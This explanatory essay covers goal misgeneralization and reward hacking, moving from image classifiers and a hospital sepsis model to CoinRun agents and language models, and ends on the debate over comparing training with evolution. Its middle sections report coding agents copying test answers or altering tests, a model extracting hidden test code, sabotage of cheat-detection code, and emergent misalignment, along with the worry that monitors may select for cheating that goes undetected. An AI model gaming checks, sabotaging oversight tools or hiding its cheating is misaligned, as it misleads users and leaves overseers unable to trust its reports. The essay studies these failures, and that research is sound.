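D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

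The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

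The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would be roughly 11 points ahead of the worst. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on distorted ones, so picking the top scorer on ordinary photographs would have been an almost random choice for pixelated ones.

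Language models differed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each job was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

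Retraining with a different random seed does not remove every shortcut. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Ink predicts cancer in those photographs, so a network that uses it will score higher on held-out photographs from the same clinics, and training will favor using it whatever the seed. The solution is to use photographs without ink, which are also what the network would be given if it were used before a surgeon had marked the lesion.

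### A hospital alarm during the pandemic

The company Epic, whose patient-record software many hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model alerts staff when the risk is high. It is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. This is much simpler than a neural network, but the weights also come from fitting past cases. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had deactivated the model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

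Wong and colleagues measured the change at 24 hospitals in a study published the same year in *JAMA Network Open*. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

Some of those extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not check how many were correct. But even if they all were, a nurse who gets more than twice as many alerts per patient has less time for each.

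The model had also done badly before the pandemic. In another 2021 study, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues examined about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan from 2018 and 2019. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83. At the usual threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the trouble in 2020 therefore probably came from moving the model to new hospitals, or from different definitions of sepsis, and the pandemic made it worse.

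### The coin at the end of the level

A neural network is worse at recognising things in blurred photographs. A trained system can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate this by experiment. Its experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

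In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin brings a reward. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and became good at them. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

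Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment but scored it differently. Their trained agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 new levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right at random. Most of the coins were on the way. In one level the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

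"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues told them apart by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. The system also had a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So one training run had produced two wrong goals, running right in the agent and reaching the wall in the critic, and neither involved the coin.

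In another game, a mouse in a maze was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

### Lost skill and misdirected skill

To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path that an agent takes. Either it is heading for some goal, perhaps the wrong one, or it is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

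chance that it is heading for a goal = G / (G + R)

where G is the probability of that path if the agent has a goal and R is its probability if it only reacts. A path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be scored 99.99 per cent. A path that wandered at random after a change of starting position scored about 7 per cent. The researchers constructed these paths themselves on a small grid, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impracticable in a complex environment. For CoinRun they relied on the plainer evidence that the agent kept getting past the obstacles.

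They argue that misdirected skill is potentially the more dangerous failure. A delivery robot that gets lost in the snow will probably stop or hit something, but one that navigates perfectly to an outdated address will deliver every parcel to the wrong house, and someone watching only its driving will see nothing wrong.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents behave consistently in new conditions. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers afterwards put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that

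chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. Training had not required this consistency. Features of the first object still attracted agents to some extent after the second round of training, even when the second object did not share them. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change an agent's final preferences considerably. A high score on the latest task therefore does not show that the agent has lost an earlier goal.

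Brown and Young's agents generally relied on shape more than colour, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' mouse. Both teams used the same broad type of network on mazes, so researchers still don't seem close to a general rule for which feature a network will learn.

### What kind of variety helps

Varied training can prevent these failures. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in the level, even outside that fifth.

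The original agent had already trained on 100,000 levels with different obstacles, which taught it to handle new ones. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety did not teach the agent to seek the coin rather than the end. Varied training cases help an agent learn the right goal only if, in some of them, that goal and its substitute call for different actions.

A few such cases may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse gets one point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well stop with a mouse that always goes to the corner. In two of their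 three games, ordinary training continued to produce the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels required different behaviour for the right goal and the wrong one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

When the cheese is not in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of up to 1, however rare such mazes are. A program that keeps the levels with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly therefore makes these rare mazes common in training. In the cheese game, every version of this method worked when the two goals differed in 1 per cent of the original levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games with as few as one such level in 100,000.

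Outside simple games, it is usually impossible to calculate the best possible score. When the program estimated it from the agent's highest score so far, one version did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. The agent had rarely done well on the informative levels, so the program underestimated its regret there. The method also needs at least one informative level to start from, or a way to make one, and the reward on that level must be correct.

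Armstrong and colleagues instead showed their agent 50 of the new CoinRun levels without telling it what would earn a reward. Their algorithm found two goals that fitted its training, in effect "get the coin" and "get to the right". An agent that pursued both got 65.42 per cent of the coins. When a person looked at one picture for each goal and picked the right goal, the figure rose to 71.70 per cent. That is a considerable gain from a single answer. However, the algorithm belongs to the company where some of the researchers worked, and they report results for this game only.

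The photographs provide evidence on a larger scale. BiT, which had much broader training, regained much of the ability that ResNet-50 lost. It scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and about five times as high on photographs with changed contrast or motion blur. BiT was also a bigger network, so the improvement can't all be credited to the extra images. Its average was far better when the contrast changed, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's.

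### What language models carry from one setting to another

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Although every answer in the training set was right, the model learned to choose answers by position, and its behaviour also changed on data it had not trained on.

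In 2023, Turpin and colleagues produced a similar effect without any training, by putting example questions in the prompt and making the answer to every one A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and the models produced reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern. Young (2026) gave newer models misleading hints. When the models followed a hint, it appeared in their preliminary reasoning but not in their answer 55.4 per cent of the time, so someone who read only the answer would often not find out what it was based on.

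Training on a narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, for example recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other teams have produced it by training models on harmful advice, unpopular tastes in art or examples of reward hacking.

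In their most informative experiment, a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a class on security. The misalignment disappeared. The model had learned to write much the same code in both cases, so its success at that task could not have shown which other habits it had learned. The original examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "do harm without saying so", but the classroom examples fit only the first rule.

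MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern in 2025 with a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. The researchers had taught the model about the available cheats, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without such teaching.

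### How often language models cheat

Reward hacking can happen even when conditions stay the same. A reward hacker scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored badly once the coin moved. Dharna and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Other researchers have measured how often coding agents do something similar.

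In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave 154 hard programming problems to three commercial coding agents. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the tests and their expected answers, which it could read or change. On the 145 problems with a clear description, Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) wrote answers to particular tests into its program three times, and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5) did so once. Google's Gemini CLI (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) never did, but it altered the testing procedure once.

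The other nine problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the description. On these, Codex copied test answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. On some of them, an agent had almost no other way to pass. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the difference from the clear problems is large. How often an agent cheats evidently depends on the test as well as the agent.

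On about a fifth of the clear problems, Claude Code wrote a borderline program, which exploited a pattern in the tests or handled only small inputs. Three of these programs passed even the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues do not count the borderline programs as reward hacking, since a partial solution may be an honest best effort, but a user who relied on the test results would still have been misled.

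Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simpler set-up and found no significant trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. But models cheat less on problems they can solve, so these models may still cheat on harder problems that the benchmark does not contain.

### One model, three estimates

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same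 basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
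| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its actions are the same in every row. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks. Long tasks matter most to the estimate when a model solves nearly all the short ones.

An employer who wants working software would naturally count cheating as failure, because extracting the answer to a test produces nothing the employer can use. This rule may still understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability, because breaking into a hidden test suite takes skill, but not the skill that the task was meant to measure. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged that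 GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If developers keep retraining until their monitors find no cheating, they will favour both models that do not cheat and models whose cheating the monitors miss, and they cannot distinguish the two from the monitors' results alone.

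## How training differs from evolution, and the dispute over the comparison

Developers who retrain a model until their monitors find no problems are selecting among models, but gradient descent makes most of the changes they select from. Conclusions about evolution apply to such models only where training and evolution work alike. The two differ in what varies, what feedback is available, what the next round inherits, who sets the selection criterion, and whether selection continues once the system is in use.

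### One gradient step and one mutation

Take a network with only two parameters, x and y, and the error

(x − 3)² + (y + 1)²

Training starts at (0, 0), where the error is 9 + 1 = 10. The slope of the error is 2(x − 3) = −6 for x and 2(y + 1) = 2 for y. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size from each parameter, so with a step size of 0.1, x moves to 0.6 and y to −0.2. The error is now 2.4² + 0.8² = 6.4. A second step cuts it to about 4.1.

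A mutation of the same length goes in a random direction. It lowers the error if it points within about 84 degrees of the steepest way down, which happens 47 per cent of the time. With two parameters, blind trial and error needs only a few extra tries.

A random mutation does far worse with a million parameters. If the mutation has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of its parts along a million perpendicular directions add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square averages a millionth. The part along the gradient is therefore typically a thousandth of the mutation's length, and nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient.

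Suppose the other 999,998 parameters start at their best values and each adds its own square to the error if it moves. Their slopes are zero, so the gradient step is the same as before. A mutation as long as that step disturbs all of them and almost always makes the network worse. Shorter mutations can help, but not much. If g is the length of the gradient and c is the share of a move that points down it, moving a distance L changes the error by

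L² − g × c × L

The best distance is gc/2, which lowers the error by g²c²/4. For a gradient step c is 1, and for a typical mutation in the half of directions that lower the error, c² is about a millionth. So even at its best distance, the mutation removes only about a millionth as much error as the gradient step. Backpropagation also finds all million slopes with only a few times the computation needed to score the network once, whereas an animal's offspring count is a single number that doesn't show which gene to change.

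A useful mutation usually disappears because its first carrier happens not to pass it on. Gradient descent updates the model directly, so it doesn't lose useful changes this way. This difference undermines conclusions about training that rest on evolution being slow and wasteful.

The same difference does not answer the objection about changed environments. If a parameter z matters only in conditions absent from training, the training loss has zero slope with respect to z. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves z at its starting value, just as ten wet years gave the hardier strain of plant no advantage. Under mutation, z would be free to drift.

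### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

The two processes are nonetheless closely related. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a single network that mutates over and over. Each mutation adds a small random number to every parameter. The network keeps any mutation that doesn't raise the error, and it keeps one that does with a probability that shrinks as the damage grows. They proved that as the mutations become very small, the average change in a parameter per mutation approaches

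−(βσ²/2) × slope

where σ is the typical size of a mutation in one parameter and β is how strictly the rule rejects harmful ones. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

This happens because a mutation and its exact opposite are equally likely, and if both are small enough, one raises the error by about as much as the other lowers it. The helpful one is more likely to be kept. Sideways movements, which barely change the error, are equally likely in either direction, so they cancel on average and leave only the downhill movement.

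Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. They averaged 1,000 runs of a network with 90 parameters and 100 runs of one with 7,489. In the larger network, the averaged parameters were essentially identical to those that gradient descent produced.

A single run can look quite different from the average. Under the strictest rule, which rejects every mutation that raises the error, the average movement downhill is about 0.4σ per mutation, while the typical sideways movement with a million parameters is about 700σ. The proof covers only one mutating network. It doesn't apply to large mutations, to populations whose members exchange genes, or to rules under which rivals affect each other's fitness.

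Random variation should produce a great deal of change in parameters that do not affect the score, but it is not by itself a reason to expect evolved and trained systems to differ on average.

### What neither process can find

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined evolution as a restricted form of learning and asked which rules it could reach in a reasonable time. A rule might specify, for example, whether a cell should make a certain protein, given the chemicals around it. In Valiant's model, each variant has a single score, its average success over all the conditions it meets. Selection keeps a variant with a better score if there is one, and otherwise one with a roughly equal score. A rule counts as reachable if the number of variants and generations needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

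Selection is more restricted than an ordinary learner because it uses only average performance across cases, while the learner can look at each case and its right answer. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in Valiant's sense is exactly as powerful as learning that uses only correlations between guesses and right answers.

Evolution can find some rules this way. If every combination of chemicals is equally common, it can find "make the protein only when A, B and C are all present", because a rule that gets part of the list right scores better. It can't find a parity rule, such as "make the protein when an odd number of the chemicals on a certain list are present". With 20 chemicals there are about a million possible lists. If the right list is A and B, a cell that uses A, B and C is wrong whenever C is present, which is half the time. A cell with any other wrong list is also wrong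 half the time, so getting close to the right list doesn't improve the score. A student who saw the individual cases could work out the list from little more than 20 of them by solving equations.

Gradient descent also does badly on large parity problems, because the slopes it follows are averages over many examples and those averages are close to zero. Evolution and gradient descent therefore both need partial credit, and what they find depends on which partial successes raise the score.

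### The same language models, trained both ways

Since 2025 researchers have been able to compare the two kinds of feedback on language models. An evolution strategy makes a number of copies of a model, adds random changes to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model by a weighted average of those changes:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (Z × ε)

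Here ε is a copy's random change, Z is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. No copy survives intact, so the method differs from natural selection, but it uses the same kind of feedback, one number for each variant.

The rival method in these experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. One model writes several answers to the same question, and the program scores each answer against the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the better answers more likely.

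Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (for example, making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). They needed only 30 copies of the model per round, while earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO.

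Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not get the same advantage using the same evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. The table compares Countdown accuracy, in per cent, for the two models that both teams trained.

| Model | Team | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
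| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead of the evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. GRPO's results changed far more between the teams than the evolution strategy's did, so the evolution strategy's original advantage probably came in large part from how the first team set up GRPO.

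Their main finding was that the model lost some of an old skill when trained with the evolution strategy. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. They tested forgetting on only one model and one old skill.

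Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, both separately and in sequence. With 300 rounds on each task separately, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four. In sequence, 300 rounds per task clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, so the researchers cut the number to 100.

They also measured how far each method had moved the model's parameters. They explain the distance as a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task:

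distance² = α² × d × T / N

where d is the number of parameters, T the number of rounds so far and N the number of copies per round. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30) this gives the predictions in the third column. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 77.5 per cent.

| After training on | Distance, evolution strategy | Predicted by random walk | Distance, GRPO | MMLU, evolution strategy | MMLU, GRPO |
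|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 86.6 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.5 | 1.2 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| Reading | 173.0 | 173.2 | 1.8 | 73.8 | 78.3 |

The formula predicts the distance almost exactly without using any information about whether the model learned anything. So nearly all the movement was drift, which in biology means change by chance. The parameters behaved like z in the earlier example.

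Researchers disagree about whether the drift caused the forgetting. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of the changes, the larger ones, accounted for the improvement on the task, and that most of the rest did little. With suitable settings, their models kept most of their other skills despite drifting far. They blame the earlier losses on overfitting, since the other teams had trained on only 200 examples per task. But when Hoy and colleagues moved their model in random directions, its scores on tasks outside the training declined in much the same way as when they moved it in the evolution strategy's direction. Overfitting can't explain the decline in the random case, because random directions aren't fitted to any examples. Drift over a long enough distance probably does some harm, and a small training set may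 add to it.

GRPO has losses of its own, which a single answer per question doesn't reveal. If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one right answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving each of two questions on any one try will solve each within 16 tries about 97 per cent of the time. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its average success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent on the first try but falls from about 97 to 50 per cent within 16 tries. Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics and compared them with the originals on several tests. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO left a model worse than the original at both 16 and 32 tries. The evolution strategy raised the averages at 1, 16 and 32 tries, although GRPO raised the first-try average more. Results on general tests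 were also mixed. In the four-task experiment, the evolution strategy improved the model's ability to follow instructions by 2.2 points, while GRPO reduced it by 1.3.

The two methods also differed in reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether they were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless there was a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the evolution strategy rewards the average performance of many slightly altered copies, so a trick that works only at one exact setting scores poorly. They tested only one task with one model, and selection shouldn't be treated as a safeguard, given the evolved programs that skipped 297 of 300 transactions.

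These experiments weaken the case for using one process to predict the other in detail. Two models can start out identical, train on the same task and reach similar scores, yet lose different skills outside that task. The task score is therefore weak evidence about those other skills under either method.

### Inheritance, purpose and use

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
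|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes of many individuals | Genes of many individuals | Parameters of one network |
| Feedback | Number of descendants | The breeder's choice | A slope for every parameter |
| What the next round inherits | Genes that build a learner | Genes that build a learner | The trained parameters |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |
| Selection during use | Continues | Continues while people breed | Stops unless developers retrain |

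A copy of a trained network has all of the original's parameters, and so everything the original learned. Children inherit their parents' genes but not their skills, so a violinist's daughter has to learn the violin from the beginning. Genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, roughly 17,000 for every bit.

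Evolution's failure to put a complicated idea into a newborn's head is therefore no evidence that training will fail to put one into a network. Language models can already explain inclusive genetic fitness, though being able to explain an idea doesn't mean they will act on it. Copying a model exactly also removes the variety that protects a population. A few peppered moths were already dark when soot blackened the trees around Manchester, but a million copies of one model all have the same weakness.

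Nobody chose descendants as the goal of natural selection, whereas developers train algorithms for a purpose. Their evaluator only approximates that purpose, and reward hacking arises from the gap between the two. Natural selection has no such gap, because an animal can't fake having descendants. But developers can notice a fault and correct it, so evolution's lack of a plan doesn't show that training must go wrong.

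The last row of the table shows a disadvantage of trained networks. Dark moths were rare in Manchester in 1848 but made up about 98 per cent of the population by 1895. A network with fixed parameters doesn't adapt to changed conditions, so the objection that a survivor may fail in a new environment applies more strongly to it than to the moths.

### The argument from contraception

The best-known use of the comparison is in an argument about what goals a trained system will have. The argument relies on the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece a quarter, so a woman who forgoes one child to help her sister raise three more increases her inclusive fitness.

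1. Natural selection judged our ancestors by inclusive genetic fitness alone, for an immensely long time.
2. People did not come to want inclusive genetic fitness. They want things that used to go with it, such as food, sex, friends and children.
3. When contraception separated sex from children, people used it, though they knew what it would do to their number of descendants.
4. Training a system by some criterion therefore need not produce a system that wants what the criterion measures, and the difference may appear only when the system gets new options.

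Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the second step with a thought experiment. Someone offers to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and install a mechanism that picks safe places with plenty of food more reliably than that enjoyment did. A being that wanted fitness above all would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers would too. He also thinks parents would still love a child who somehow exchanged DNA for silicon. The essayist Gwern Branwen adds that a man could have hundreds of offspring by donating sperm, at almost no cost, but hardly any men try.

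Soares thinks it should be uncontroversial that people don't maximise their fitness. He also believes that the future would go badly if an AI's goals contained human welfare only in the way that human goals contain fitness, though he considers this more open to argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the comparison with evolution. They conclude that developers cannot count on gradient descent to give a very capable AI the goals they intend.

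One example is enough to refute the idea that a system always acquires the goals its training rewards, but it is poor evidence of how often, or how far, a system's goals differ from those rewarded. Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, similarly accepts the weaker claim that behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows it will by default shift catastrophically.

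### Is fitness a target?

Sotala objects mainly to the first step. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a separate goal of selection. Selection favoured pale moths on clean trees, dark moths on sooty ones, and pale moths again when the air cleared. In each case, the favoured colour had the higher fitness by definition.

He makes the point with a moth breeder who likes pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of the pale version of a gene, 48 carry one of each version and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder allows all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third to breed. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new count by the old gives their fitnesses, 45 and 32.5. Anyone watching would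 say the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and calling the process "optimising for fitness" adds nothing to that description.

On this view, evolution selected people for particular desires, which they still have. Most people still want children and look after them. Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link that had always held, because some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide. He thinks people have always had competing desires whose weights depend on circumstances. An AI trained for one constant purpose might pursue it even more reliably, because nobody would have trained it for many others.

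Defenders reply that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because a mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Most people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population level in the long run, and this is new. Critics answer that there are more than 8 billion people, so the human brain has been an extraordinary success by evolutionary standards. That is true, but the number reflects success in past environments, as it did for the wet-year plants.

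A second reply applies Sotala's description to gradient descent. If evolution selected only for "whatever traits spread at the time", then training selects only for "whatever lowers the error on the current examples", which leaves out the developers' purpose. Keeping the criterion constant doesn't solve this if every example has the same peculiarity, as when the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

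Sotala's objection undermines the picture of evolution as a trainer that wanted one thing and got another, so it also undermines any estimate of how badly the training failed. But the fourth step still holds if it is reworded. A process that rewards a trait in one set of conditions instils something that worked in those conditions, and the people in charge may have cared about something else.

### Genes, rewards and values

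The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that the argument compares the wrong things. Evolution affected people's values only indirectly, by shaping the genome, which builds a brain with certain reward circuits and ways of learning. The brain then acquires its values from a lifetime of experience. On this view, evolution corresponds to a slow search over network designs and reward functions in machine learning, and a person's learning corresponds to gradient descent.

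Contraception is less surprising in light of what people's reward circuits reinforce. Sex is rewarding whether or not a child follows, so someone who uses contraception is still doing what their own circuits reinforced. The mismatch is between what evolution selected for and what those circuits reward, and it arose partly because no ancestor had a concept of genetic fitness for selection to act on. Developers, by contrast, can directly reward the behaviour they want, millions of times in one training run.

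People don't simply want whatever triggers their reward circuits, however. Many refuse to try heroin because they foresee that they would come to want it, and they care more about their work or their families. So a learner's goals can differ from its reward signal within a single lifetime as well. This is some reason to think that an AI wouldn't seize control of its own reward, but also that it might not learn exactly the goal its designers wrote into the reward.

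Developers also run a slow outer search, in which they try out reward functions, training data and designs, and keep whichever produce the best models. Pope's objection undermines the argument that gradient descent will fail to instil its criterion because evolution failed to instil its own, since the two processes work on different objects. The objection doesn't show that developers will choose rewards that match their purpose.

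### Dogs, foxes and hens

Other critics think selective breeding is the closer comparison, because breeders decide what to reward and where the animals live. They usually cite dogs. Over more than 10,000 years, people turned wolves into animals that mostly like human company and seldom attack without provocation. Dogs also have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves.

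In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few decades his laboratory had foxes that wagged their tails and sought out people, which is evidence that a criterion applied with some care can change an animal's dispositions as well as its outward behaviour. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears and white patches, which nobody had selected for. How many of these extra traits came from the selection is uncertain, since Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the founders came from Canadian fur farms, where some of the traits already existed. Hens selected for laying well, which pecked each other to death, are a clearer example of selection bringing unwanted traits.

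The comparison with dog breeding also fails for some purposes. Breeders wait for useful variation and see only how an animal behaves, whereas gradient descent can correct every parameter at once. Dogs also never get the chance to remake their surroundings. One critic who finds dogs reassuring concedes that a vastly more intelligent dog might prefer better owners to the ones it has. Selective breeding undermines the claim that optimisation never produces the dispositions people want, but it leaves open whether those dispositions would persist in an animal with many more options.

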